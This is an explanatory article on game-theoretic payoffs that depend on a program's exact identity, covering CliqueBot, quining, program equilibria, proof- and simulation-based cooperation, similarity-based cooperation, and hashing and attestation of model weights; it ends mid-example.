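# Payoffs that depend on exact code identity: clique strategies, weight hashes and model attestation

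## What it means for a payoff to depend on which program you are

In game theory and decision theory, a payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent. It normally depends on what the agent and the other parties do. An identity-keyed payoff depends on which exact program the agent is, so two agents that behave identically can receive different payoffs. The idea applies mainly to software, because a program has an exact text that another program can read, copy and compare character by character.

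Two short programs, A and B, both ignore their input and always cooperate. Their files differ only in that B's has an extra comment, a note for human readers that the computer skips when it runs the program. A third program, the counterpart, holds a copy of A's file and compares it with the file of the program it faces. It cooperates if the two match in every character and defects otherwise. The counterpart therefore cooperates with A and defects against B, even though A and B always make the same choice.

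What this costs B depends on the game. The usual one for such cases is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's move, to cooperate or to defect. The payoffs here are those of Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
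|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting raises their own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2. Each therefore does better by defecting, but if both defect, they get 1 each instead of the 2 each they would get if both cooperated. The game has no second round in which to retaliate, and the players have no reputation to protect.

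The exact numbers are a convention. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) requires only that a lone defector gets the most, followed by each of two cooperators, then each of two defectors, then a lone cooperator. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023), a cooperator gives the other player an adjustable amount G, while a defector keeps 1 for itself. Setting G to 2 gives the table above.

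A therefore earns 2 against the counterpart, and B earns 0. If both programs always defected, A would earn 3 and B would earn 1. In both cases, the comment lowers B's payoff by 2 points, the value of the counterpart's cooperation.

### Source code, weights and hashes

In a program game, each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code (the text a programmer writes) before choosing a move. The best-known identity check in these games is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's file is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Duclaux and colleagues also count company bylaws and government constitutions as programs, since these too commit a player in advance to a rule that others can inspect.

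A neural network's source code reveals little about what the network does. The code specifies the architecture, meaning the sequence of arithmetic steps, but what the network computes also depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Two networks with the same architecture and different weights may behave in almost entirely different ways. For such agents, reading the other player's program therefore means reading its weights. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this is awkward, because if two networks are to read each other, at least one must take in a network with at least as many weights as its own, whereas most successful models are far larger than their inputs.

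Checking whether two files are identical is much easier than working out what either one does, and comparing their hashes makes it easier still. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The US standards agency NIST defines a hash function as one whose output has a fixed length, however long the input. It approves only functions designed so that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. Such pairs must exist, since there are more possible files than possible hashes, but in practice files with the same hash can be treated as identical. The approved functions are also meant to be one-way, so a developer can publish the hash of secret weights without revealing them.

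Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, as NIST notes in its glossary. Hashes are therefore good at detecting tampering, but they can't measure how much of the file was changed. A model with one altered bit fails the check in the same way as an unrelated model. To accept several versions, a checker has to keep an allow-list of their hashes.

A hash also identifies a file, which is not quite the same as identifying an agent. For agents built on large language models, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, list what two of them must share to be the exact same agent:

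- the base model
- its quantization, meaning the numerical precision at which the weights are stored
- the orchestration, meaning the software around the model that manages its calls and tools
- the instructions in the prompt

A hash of the weight file, as the machine loads it, covers only the first two, so two agents with matching weights and opposite instructions would pass the same check. Kundu and colleagues consider it common for interacting agents to run on the same model family but rare for an agent to meet an exact copy of itself. A remote machine may also report one file's hash while running another. Attestation, which is signed evidence about what software or model a machine is running, is meant to address this problem.

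### Same file and same behavior

Two programs are byte-identical if their code matches character for character. They are functionally equivalent if they give the same output on every input, even if their code differs. A and B are functionally equivalent but not byte-identical.

An algorithm is distinct from both its input-output behavior and the code that implements it. One program might sort a list of names by repeatedly swapping neighbors that are out of order, while another splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. These are different algorithms that produce the same output. Each can also be written in endless ways, with different variable names, spacing or comments, and a byte check treats every version as a different program. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, observes that a program that requires a byte-for-byte match rejects one that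 is merely formatted differently or written in another language. Critch gives the example of two agents that defect against each other only because one is written in C++ and the other in Python.

Neural networks can also compute the same function with different weight files. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the file and its hash but not the function, apart from possible rounding differences.

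Adding a comment to a program that refers to its own text can change how the program behaves. If a program cooperates only with files that match its own, the comment changes which file it matches, so the edited version no longer behaves like the original on every input. A and B avoid this complication because neither reads any text.

Functional equivalence is also much harder to establish than byte identity. A computer can compare two files in a single pass, but computability theory shows that no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they agree on every input. A checker therefore has to rely on proofs about particular programs, tests on a sample of inputs, or a comparison of files.

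Even functional equivalence may be too strict a requirement for cooperation. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call byte-identical programs "syntactically identical" and object that a rule requiring this excludes many suitable partners. Their examples include programs that behave differently in some cases but are still worth cooperating with.

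An agent's policy is the full rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The rule covers situations that never arise, so the agent's past actions reveal only part of it. Functionally equivalent programs have the same policy.

### What a payoff can depend on

The payoff in the opening case depends on a program's exact bytes, but most payoffs depend on looser conditions. The table lists the conditions from loosest to strictest, and the last column applies each one to A and B, the two programs that differ by a comment.

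| The payoff depends on | Everyday example | Do A and B get the same? |
|---|---|---|
| The act | A toll booth charges every car that drives through | Yes |
| The policy | A friend lends money to someone who would pay it back | Yes |
| Results on a test set | A learner gets a license by passing a driving test | Yes |
| A proven property | A city opens a bridge once engineers show by calculation that it will bear the load | Yes, if the checker finds a proof for both |
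| A similarity score | A teacher rejects an essay because software rates it 80 percent the same as another | Depends on what the score compares |
| A family or developer label | An employer interviews only graduates of one university | Yes, if both carry the label |
| Exact bytes | A website rejects a password with one wrong character | No |

The loan shows why the policy needs its own row. The friend hands over the money before any repayment, so the payoff depends on what the borrower would do, and the borrower's later act can't affect it. Someone who would not repay may never get the loan, and so may never have the chance to default.

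A test set only samples a program's policy, so it can miss the one situation in which the program misbehaves, as a driving test on a dry afternoon reveals little about driving on ice. A proof holds for every case its statement covers, including untested ones. In a program game, a program could search for a proof that "this program will cooperate with me" before cooperating. But any real program has to stop searching at some point, and a longer file may need a longer proof, so Critch lets the permitted proof length grow with the length of the other program's code. With a fixed limit, a long enough comment could in principle keep B from getting cooperation even here.

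A similarity score measures how alike two agents are without revealing either one's code. In the setting of Oesterheld and colleagues, this score is all the agents observe about each other. Kundu and colleagues propose computing it from the agents' decisions and stated reasoning on a set of benchmark questions, ignoring their architecture, training and prompts. Any score based only on A's and B's decisions on the same questions would rate them perfectly alike, but a score that compared their source code would find a small difference.

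The label doesn't fit neatly into this ordering. It can carry very little information. Duclaux and colleagues describe agents that know hardly more about each other than that they share a base model family or company, and a developer can change a model's behavior a good deal while keeping its name. Yet a label can also distinguish two programs that behave identically if they come from different companies, which no test of behavior could do. So a program that meets a stricter condition need not meet all the looser ones. The ordering roughly tracks how much the payoff depends on which program an agent is rather than on what the program does.

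### Behavior-only fairness

Some decision theorists hold that a fair decision problem should stay at the behavioral end of this range. Under this condition, behavior-only fairness, an agent's payoff depends only on its choices and policies, never directly on the algorithm behind them.

Suppose somebody offers $10 to any agent that picks X and nothing to any agent that picks Y. This offer satisfies the condition because the payoff doesn't depend on why an agent picks X. Now suppose the $10 goes only to an agent that picks X because X comes first in the alphabet. An agent that picks X because it wants the money gets nothing. The two agents made the same choice but receive different payoffs because they arrived at it differently. This would be true even if they made the same choice in every other situation they could face.

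A byte check is stricter than the alphabet rule, which pays every agent that reasons in the approved way, however its programmer wrote it down. Under a byte check, the counterpart pays only one of A and B, even though both go through the same steps to the same choice.

The condition allows a counterpart to read an agent's code, work out what the program will do, and treat it accordingly. If every program with the same policy gets the same treatment, the payoff still depends on behavior. A counterpart that reads the code only to look for an exact match breaks the condition. So does a label that leads to different payments for two programs with the same policy.

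Behavior-only fairness matters in decision theory because theorists compare decision rules by how well the agents who follow them do. For any rule, it is easy to invent a problem that fines whoever uses it, and such a loss seems to reveal little about whether the rule leads to good choices. The condition is meant to exclude these problems, though whether it excludes the right ones is disputed.

The first remaining question is how common payoffs that depend on program identity are in tournament programs, language model behavior and company systems. The second is what their being common or rare would imply for the idea that a fair decision problem bases payoffs only on agents' behavior.

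## Theory of programs that cooperate only with exact copies

Three authors independently devised the program now called CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. The economist Preston McAfee described it first, in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard described it in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), and learned of McAfee's result just before the article went to print. Howard was examining the old argument that two rational players in the same situation will reason alike and therefore choose alike, so mutual cooperation is the best outcome they can reach. To keep free will out of the discussion, Howard replaced the people with programs that read each other's text.

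*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) reached the same program from computer science, starting from the fact that a computer can both run a program and read it as a file. In the paper's example, two programmers each decide whether to open their private disk space to the public. Each most wants to keep their own space closed while the other opens theirs, which makes the choice a Prisoner's Dilemma.

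The name CliqueBot came later, from LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. In pseudocode:

```
CliqueBot(other_program):
    if other_program == my_program:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

The second line assumes the program can read its own text. Tennenholtz's programming language makes this possible through a built-in name for the running program's file. McAfee and Howard did not use such a feature, so they had to show that a program can contain enough information to recognize itself.

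### How a program can contain its own source

Storing a complete copy of the program inside the program doesn't work. The copy would have to contain another copy, and so on forever. The solution, called quining, is to store only part of the text and use it twice. Howard explains it with an algorithm in plain English, which works like this:

1. Write the checking instructions, ending with a remark that a quotation follows. Call this text T.
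2. After T, write T again in quotation marks. The whole file is now T followed by "T".
3. To check another file, compare its first part with the quoted text.
4. Compare the rest of that file with the quoted text too, this time with quotation marks around it.
5. If both parts match, the other file is also T followed by "T", so it is identical to this one.

The file consists of T followed by T in quotation marks, so it needs to contain only a copy of T, not a copy of the whole file. Howard also wrote the program in BASIC. This version has 18 lines of instructions, the same 18 lines stored as data, and a line that marks the end. It compares its stored lines first with the other program's instructions and then with that program's data.

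The recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene published in 1938, guarantees that this is always possible. Suppose every program has a number, and let h(x, y) be any computable rule that takes two program numbers and gives a move. Then there is a program whose own number is x and which plays h(x, y) against every opponent y, as if it had been told its own number. Nakayama's *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* applies the theorem to the rule "cooperate if x = y, otherwise defect", which gives CliqueBot.

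### Why neither player gains by switching

A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the players' choices are the programs they submit. Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium. The proof below uses the payoffs given earlier, which are also Howard's.

Suppose the column player submits CliqueBot. If the row player submits the same file, both programs find a match and cooperate, so the row player earns 2. If the row player submits any other file, the column player's program defects. The row player then earns 1 by defecting, 0 by cooperating, or something in between by choosing at random. Switching therefore lowers the row player's payoff by at least 1 point. The same reasoning applies to the column player, so neither can gain by switching.

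The proof covers every possible replacement because CliqueBot only checks whether the other file is identical to its own, without analyzing what that file does. The row player's choice of program therefore determines the other player's move, whereas the usual argument for defecting assumes that move is fixed.

CliqueBot is also unexploitable, LaVictoire and colleagues' term for a program that never cooperates with one that defects against it. CliqueBot cooperates only with its own copy, and the copy always cooperates back.

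Cooperation is not guaranteed, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. If one player submits such a program, the other can earn at most 1, whatever program they submit.

Howard answers the objection that two copies of a program are really a single player, and so face no dilemma, by pointing out that the check could cover only the subroutine a program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two programs could then differ in everything else and still cooperate. Howard also notes that the method can produce two different programs, P and Q, each of which recognizes the other but not itself, so this kind of cooperation doesn't depend on the players being the same.

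### The folk theorem for program games

Tennenholtz extends the idea from the Prisoner's Dilemma to any game with finitely many players and moves. The result depends on each player's threat point, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because a player facing certain defection can still defect.

By the folk theorem for program games, a program equilibrium can produce a combination of payoffs if and only if every player gets at least their threat point and the players could produce the same payoffs by choosing their moves independently, at random if they wish.

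To support such an outcome, all the players submit the same file. It lists each player's move and the punishment the others should use against that player. When run, the file looks up which player it is acting for and compares the other files with its own. If they all match, it makes that player's listed move. If one player's file differs, it carries out the punishment for that player, who then earns no more than their threat point and so gains nothing by switching. Conversely, in a two-player game, no equilibrium can leave a player below their threat point, because that player could switch to a program that ignores the opponent's code and makes whatever random choice guarantees the threat point.

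Exact copying can support very unequal outcomes. Suppose both players of the Prisoner's Dilemma submit a file with these instructions: if the files match, player 1 cooperates and player 2 cooperates with probability 3/4; otherwise, defect. On average, player 1 earns 3/4 × 2 = 1.5, and player 2 earns 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 3 = 2.25. Player 1 would prefer an equal split, but would earn at most 1 by submitting any other file. If player 2's probability of cooperating falls to 1/2, player 1 earns exactly 1 and player 2 earns 2.5. Below 1/2, player 1 would do better by submitting a file that always defects.

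Similar theorems for repeated games rely on the threat of retaliation in later rounds. In a program game, the punishment comes in the same round because each program reads the other's file before moving. But the theorem doesn't predict which files the players will choose, and with many possible equilibria, the players need some way to coordinate on one.

It also leaves out outcomes that need a shared coin toss. Suppose two friends each choose between a concert and a football match. If they meet, the one who prefers that event gets 2 and the other gets 1; if they miss each other, both get nothing. A shared coin toss would give them 1.5 each on average. If they randomize separately, as Tennenholtz's programs do, the best equal payoff is 0.75 each, because they often end up in different places. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* likewise describes program equilibria as more efficient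 than a game's ordinary equilibria but not fully efficient.

### The effect of one added space

Suppose the column player adds a single space to CliqueBot's file. In Tennenholtz's language, where a program can look up its own text, both programs now detect a difference and defect. Each player earns 1 instead of 2, although most programmers would consider the two programs the same.

In Howard's version, the result depends on where the column player adds the space. If it goes into both the instructions and the stored copy, the edited program checks for its own new text, and both programs again defect. If it goes only into the instructions, the edited program still checks for the original text, which matches the row player's file. The edited program therefore cooperates while the row player's program defects, so the column player gets 0 and the row player gets 3.

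In that last case the two programs compute the same function. Each cooperates with the original text and defects against everything else. Yet against an opponent running the original, the original earns 2 and the edited version earns 0. Nakayama proves that for every self-recognizing program, there is a different program that computes the same function, cooperates with it and is exploited by it.

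LaVictoire and colleagues point out that even the two original programs would have defected against each other, because Howard wrote in BASIC and McAfee in the notation of recursion theory. To cooperate, programmers must agree on an exact text before the game starts. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) calls the equilibrium "fragile and unlikely to be realized in practice". In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the equilibria behind Tennenholtz's folk theorem "very brittle". Both papers turn instead to programs that simulate their opponents, while LaVictoire and colleagues use programs that search for proofs about their opponents. The fragility probably matters a great deal when strangers program independently, and much less when one developer gives every player the same file.

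An allow-list of program texts helps somewhat, but Barasz and colleagues note that it must include only programs that will cooperate in return. Programmers who write different programs therefore still have to know about each other in advance.

Nakayama replaces the list with a rule. The program accepts any file that can be made by adding redundant instructions to a common ancestor, which covers infinitely many variants. Programs from families with different ancestors still defect against each other, however similarly they behave. The rule can't cover every equivalent program, because there is no general test for whether two programs behave the same way.

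### Populations of defectors and rival cliques

Howard imagines a tournament with five CliqueBots and five unconditional defectors, in which every program plays every other once. A CliqueBot earns 2 from each of the four other CliqueBots and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. A defector earns 1 from each of its nine opponents, for a total of 9.

The same comparison holds for any mix of the two types. In a large population where programs meet at random and a share x are CliqueBots, a CliqueBot earns on average 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x, while a defector always earns 1. A lone CliqueBot does as well as the defectors, and if there are two, both do better. Adding unconditional cooperators doesn't change the ranking, since CliqueBots and defectors both earn 3 from each of them.

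A population of only CliqueBots is also hard to invade. A few newcomers running any other program earn at most 1 in nearly all their games, while the CliqueBots earn 2 in nearly all of theirs. Howard concludes that the newcomers die out if unsuccessful programs become rarer over time.

CliqueBots do less well when several versions exist. Suppose a share p of the population runs one version and the remaining 1 − p runs another that differs by a space. A member of the first clique meets a copy with probability p, so it earns

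2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p.

A member of the second earns

2(1 − p) + 1p = 2 − p.

The first clique does better whenever p is above one half. With a 70 to 30 split, its members average 1.7 and the others 1.3. If programmers copy whatever is earning most, whichever clique starts larger will grow until it takes over.

The choice of code is therefore a convention, like driving on the left or the right. Users do best by choosing what most others choose, so a better program can lose. Suppose the second version runs faster and earns an extra 0.2 per game. It then earns 2.2 − p, which exceeds 1 + p only if p is below 0.6. Until the faster version reaches 40 percent of the population, its users would do better to switch to the slower one.

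The divisions also lower the population's average payoff to 2 − 2p(1 − p). An even split between two cliques reduces it to 1.5, which is halfway between the payoffs for mutual defection and full cooperation. With ten cliques of equal size, members average only 1.1 each. LaVictoire and colleagues compare such a population to an all-out war between cliques.

### Economists' models of recognizing the same strategy

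Economists have studied similar recognition among people. *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation*, a 1999 working paper by David Levine and Wolfgang Pesendorfer that became a journal article in 2007, treats a strategy as a rule of thumb that a person uses in many situations. Others may learn that person's rule by watching their earlier dealings, or from signs such as blushing after a lie. In the basic version of the model, players can always tell before a game whether their opponent uses the same strategy.

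Players reconsider their strategies one at a time. A player usually adopts the highest-earning strategy in use, but occasionally imitates someone at random. Players try unused strategies so rarely that even one player doing so is less likely than the whole population changing strategy through random imitation.

Levine and Pesendorfer prove that in the long run such a population spends nearly all its time in efficient outcomes. The strategy that achieves this chooses the best symmetric outcome with players who use the same strategy. With anyone else, it takes the action that maximizes its own payoff minus the opponent's in the worst case. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it plays as CliqueBot does.

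The proof compares how many players must change strategy by chance for the population to move in each direction. A population of defectors can switch to CliqueBot once one player invents the strategy and a second happens to copy it, since the two then earn more than everyone else. Switching back would require nearly every player to abandon CliqueBot by chance. The result goes beyond Tennenholtz's theorem, under which permanent defection and cooperation are both equilibria.

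Rival versions survive even in this model. If two strategies differ only in an irrelevant detail, players don't recognize them as the same. Usually everyone uses one version, but the population occasionally switches to another, and during the switch users of the two versions punish each other.

Cooperation suffers when recognition is unreliable, because players punish opponents who appear to use a different strategy even when everyone is using the same one. In one of Levine and Pesendorfer's examples, signals of middling quality leave players worse off than if they had ignored the signals. The 2007 journal version of *The evolution of cooperation through imitation* reports that more accurate information generally leads to more efficient outcomes.

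In their model, a strategy that can pass for any other eliminates cooperation. Howard discusses the same danger in biology, where a gene might give its carriers a visible label, such as a green beard, and make them generous to others who have it. A mutant with the beard but without the generosity would receive help and give none. CliqueBot avoids this because the label it checks is the program itself, so nobody can copy the label without also copying the behavior.

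Block and Levine (2012), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information, and Repeated Games*, extend the model to players with different roles, such as citizens and officials. Players in different roles can't use the same strategy in any simple sense, so Block and Levine let them compare codes of conduct, which specify how players in every role should act. Players reward those who follow the same code and punish those who don't. With perfect recognition, Block and Levine prove a folk theorem much like Tennenholtz's. Their later paper, *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication*, shows that the theorem can hold even when only some players learn about violations, provided they can make public announcements.

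They also calculate how reliable recognition has to be. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 5 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player 0. A warning that the opponent uses a different code appears with probability q when this is true and with probability p when it is false. Players who follow the code cooperate unless they see a warning, and they earn 5 − 4p on average. Someone who always defects against them earns 6 − 5q. Following the code therefore pays more when

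q > 1/5 + 4p/5.

Without false alarms, catching slightly more than 20 percent of defectors is enough. With a false alarm rate of 10 percent, the requirement rises to 28 percent.

Block and Levine suggest that a program could get such signals by comparing a random sample of lines instead of the whole file. Suppose a file has 100 lines, and a defector changes only the one that makes the program cooperate. Checking 20 random lines catches the change 20 percent of the time, so 21 lines would be enough to deter it.

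Repeating the game lowers the required probability of detection further. Over T rounds, where T is at least 2, it only has to exceed 1/(4T + 2). The most profitable deviation is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 1 point if it goes unnoticed. If the opponent detects the changed code at the start, the deviator loses the benefits of cooperation in every round. With ten rounds the threshold is about 2.4 percent, so checking three of the 100 lines would be enough.

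## Programs that check what the other program will do

CliqueBots compare files, so one added space stops two of them from cooperating. A program could avoid this by cooperating with everything functionally equivalent to it, but there is no general test for equivalence. Levine and Szentes (2006) proved this for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in *Can A Turing Player Identify Itself?* Their result is a problem for models like Levine and Pesendorfer's, in which players can tell whether an opponent uses the same strategy.

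### Why no program can recognize all its equivalents

The result follows from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. No program can solve it in every case. If one could, a second program could use it to predict its own behavior and then do the opposite, stopping if the prediction was "runs forever" and looping if it was "stops". *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's version of this argument, that with perfect introspection you could find out what you were about to do and then do something else.

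Now suppose that a program M always produces a move, and that it cooperates with exactly those programs that are functionally equivalent to it. To find out whether some other program P ever stops, write a third program, Q. Against an opponent whose file has n characters, Q works like this:

1. Run P for n steps.
2. If P is still running, make the move that M would make against this opponent.
3. If P has stopped, make the opposite move.

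If P runs forever, Q always plays as M does, so the two are equivalent and M cooperates with Q. If P stops after 5,000 steps, Q plays differently from M against every opponent whose file has at least 5,000 characters, so M defects against Q. Running M against Q would therefore determine whether P stops. No program can determine this for every P, so M can't exist.

The problem also arises in games that people play. *Magic* (2019) shows how to build a general-purpose computer from Magic: The Gathering cards, and concludes that no procedure can always tell whether two strategies for the game are equivalent.

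### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out only a test that works for all programs. If two programs always stop and accept finitely many inputs, a checker can compare them on every input, although there are about 10³⁰ possible inputs of 100 bits. Restricting how programs reason can also help. Barasz and colleagues define a class of agents that act only on what they can prove about their opponents' moves. A computer can work out how any two of these agents will play, and two of the researchers wrote a program that does so.

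A checker can also use a test that never accepts a wrong program but rejects some right ones. If CliqueBots removed comments and extra spaces from both files before comparing them, versions that differed only in those details would cooperate. Cooper and colleagues use a similar test. No program can always tell whether another program's move depends on its private random numbers, so theirs checks whether the other program reads them.

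For the current game, a program only needs to determine what its opponent will do against it, not how the opponent would treat other programs. It can do this by proof or by simulation.

### Cooperating after finding a proof

Barasz and colleagues describe FairBot, a program that searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. The proofs start from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so these axioms can also be used to prove statements about what programs do and what can be proved. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

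Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is hard to see because each seems to need a proof about the other first, which suggests that both searches will fail and both programs will defect. Critch has seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try this question without hints, and all of them got it wrong at first.

The two programs cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. The proof uses Löb's theorem. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that whenever the axioms can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", they can also prove the statement itself. This is surprising because the "if" sentence sounds harmless for any statement, so one might expect the axioms to prove it even for statements they can't prove.

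Applied to two FairBots, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate", and suppose it has a proof.
2. Each FairBot's search will then find a proof that the other cooperates, so each will cooperate. The statement is therefore true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 use only the instructions in the two programs, so the axioms can prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true.
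4. By Löb's theorem, the statement has a proof.
5. Each search succeeds, and both programs cooperate.

These programs can cooperate without having identical code. Barasz and colleagues note that FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and that they can even use different axioms, provided the axioms share a common core strong enough for the argument.

The outcome depends on what the programs search for. In Filan's *49* (2026), a podcast interview, Oesterheld points out that the proof treats "cooperate" and "defect" as mere labels. If a program defects when it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and cooperates otherwise, the same argument shows that two copies of it will defect against each other.

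Since a real program has to stop searching eventually, Critch's version defects if it has tried every proof of up to k characters without success. Critch proves a form of Löb's theorem for limited proof lengths, which implies that two such programs cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. Levine's survey lists how large the limits must be as an open problem. The search also takes an enormous amount of computation, since an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters to try. Duclaux and colleagues, who have verified the cooperation result with a computer proof checker, therefore prove what such programs would do instead of running them.

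FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, so it gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot exploits unconditional cooperators but still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

The second proof is harder because PrudentBot must show that the FairBot's search fails in order to show that it defects, and this requires stronger axioms. When searches have a length limit, proving that one fails may take more characters than the limit allows. Duclaux and colleagues therefore leave open whether two length-limited PrudentBots cooperate.

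Oesterheld isn't sure that exploiting unconditional cooperators is wise. A player might choose at random between submitting such a cooperator and submitting a program that simulates the opponent's play against the cooperator and rewards the opponent only if it cooperates. An opponent that meets the cooperator can't tell whether the game is real or a simulation.

### Cooperating after a simulation

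The simplest program that simulates its opponent runs the opponent's code with its own file as the input, then copies the resulting move. If both players submit a program like this, each simulates the other forever. Oesterheld's program avoids this by cooperating without simulation with a small probability ε and simulating its opponent otherwise. It resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

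When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without simulating its opponent. The program simulating it copies that move, as does each earlier program in the chain. Both players therefore cooperate with certainty, however small ε is.

With ε = 0.1, a program has a 0.9 chance of starting a simulation, the simulated program has a 0.9 chance of starting another, and so on. The chain reaches a depth of at least n with probability 0.9ⁿ, so its expected depth is

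0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9/0.1 = 9.

Each player's program therefore needs 9 simulations on average, or 10 runs counting the first. About one chain in a hundred reaches a depth of 44 or more. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, so lowering ε to 0.01 raises it to 99.

A larger ε saves time but makes the program easier to exploit. When ε is 0.1, the simulating program earns 0.9 on average against a program that always defects, and the defector earns 1.2. The defector would earn 2 by cooperating. With these payoffs, defection is better only if ε exceeds one half. An opponent cannot cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, because it receives the same input in both.

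Filan objects that two programs certain to cooperate waste time simulating each other, and Oesterheld largely agrees. One remedy is to analyze the code first and skip the simulations when their result is obvious. Filan also suggests cooperating immediately with an exact copy and simulating all other programs, which would make byte identity a shortcut instead of a requirement for cooperation.

The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a way to avoid nested simulation by testing how the opponent plays against an unconditional cooperator. This doesn't work because a hostile opponent can read the code it faces, recognize the cooperator, cooperate with it to pass the test, and then defect in the real game.

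Simulation becomes harder with three players. Each run has two opponents to simulate, so with ε = 0.1 it starts 1.8 further runs on average, and the number of runs grows at every level. Cooper and colleagues avoid this with a shared series of random numbers that fixes the depth in advance. Each program passes a shortened series to the programs it simulates, so they start closer to the end.

### Which of these programs cooperate with each other

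Programmers who give up on exact copying might still choose different replacements for it. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that this need not prevent cooperation. The note covers four programs:

- FairBot
- PrudentBot, with one adjustment
- the simulating program
- a FairBot variant that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent will too"

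Every pair of them cooperates, and every pair is a program equilibrium if ε is small enough.

FairBot and the simulating program cooperate for much the same reason as two FairBots do. If a proof exists that the simulating program cooperates, FairBot finds it and cooperates. The simulating program then cooperates too, either outright or by copying FairBot. So if the statement "the simulating program cooperates" has a proof, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it does have a proof.

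PrudentBot needs the adjustment because the simulating program occasionally cooperates with a program that always defects. The original PrudentBot requires proof that its opponent is certain to defect against such a program, so it would reject the simulating program. Oesterheld's version requires only proof that the opponent defects with at least a chosen probability, which can be at most 0.9 if ε is 0.1. These results assume unlimited proof searches, so they don't show what length-limited PrudentBots do.

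None of the four programs can establish cooperation with CliqueBot, which defects because their files differ from its own. The three proof-based programs find no proof of cooperation and defect too, so both sides earn 1. The simulating program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies CliqueBot's defection. With ε = 0.1, it earns 0.9 on average and CliqueBot earns 1.2. A programmer who submits CliqueBot therefore gives up the 2 points available from any of the other four programs, unless the opponent submits the same file.

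### What each approach needs

| | CliqueBot | FairBot | Simulating program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it must read** | The other file's exact text | Code it can prove things about | Code it can run |
| **Running cost** | One pass through the file | A proof search that is impractical at useful lengths | 9 simulations on average against its own kind, if ε = 0.1 |
| **Harmless changes it tolerates** | None | Any that leave a short enough proof of cooperation | Any that leave the other program's move unchanged |

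Simulation is probably the most practical of the three when programmers work independently. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, but a program can run the network without such a proof.

The last row of the table describes robustness only informally. Oesterheld told Filan that researchers have not formalized robustness as a solution concept, partly because it is unclear which deviations should count as harmless. For example, it isn't obvious how much a program should punish an opponent that cooperates 95 percent of the time instead of always.

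Time limits make simulation less tolerant than the table suggests. The forum post describes a program that simulates its opponent for at most one second and defects if it has no answer by then. It might cooperate with a fast opponent and defect against a slower one that would have made the same move. As with a limit on proof length, two programs with the same policy can then earn different payoffs because they were written differently, even though nobody compared their files.

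## Cooperation that depends on a measure of similarity

A program can also base its move on how similar the two players' programs are, without reading the other program's code. This approach lies between CliqueBot's exact match, which fails if one space is added, and checking what the other program will do, which requires proofs or simulations. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* models it as a game in which two players each submit a policy. Each policy receives one number that measures how different the two policies are, usually with some random error, and then chooses a move in an ordinary game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. CliqueBot is the limiting case, in which the number is 0 for identical files and 1 for all others.

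As before, a cooperator gives the other player G, and a defector keeps 1. So far G has been 2, but it can be any number above 1.

### A worked example with thresholds

The simplest policies cooperate if the observed number is at or below a threshold, and defect otherwise. Such policies differ only in their thresholds, so the natural measure of difference is the gap between the two players' thresholds. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, each player sees this gap plus a separate random error between 0 and 1.

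If both players use a threshold of 1, the gap is 0. Each program sees a number between 0 and 1, so both always cooperate. Now suppose the row player lowers their threshold by e, where e is at most one half. Both programs then see e plus their own random error:

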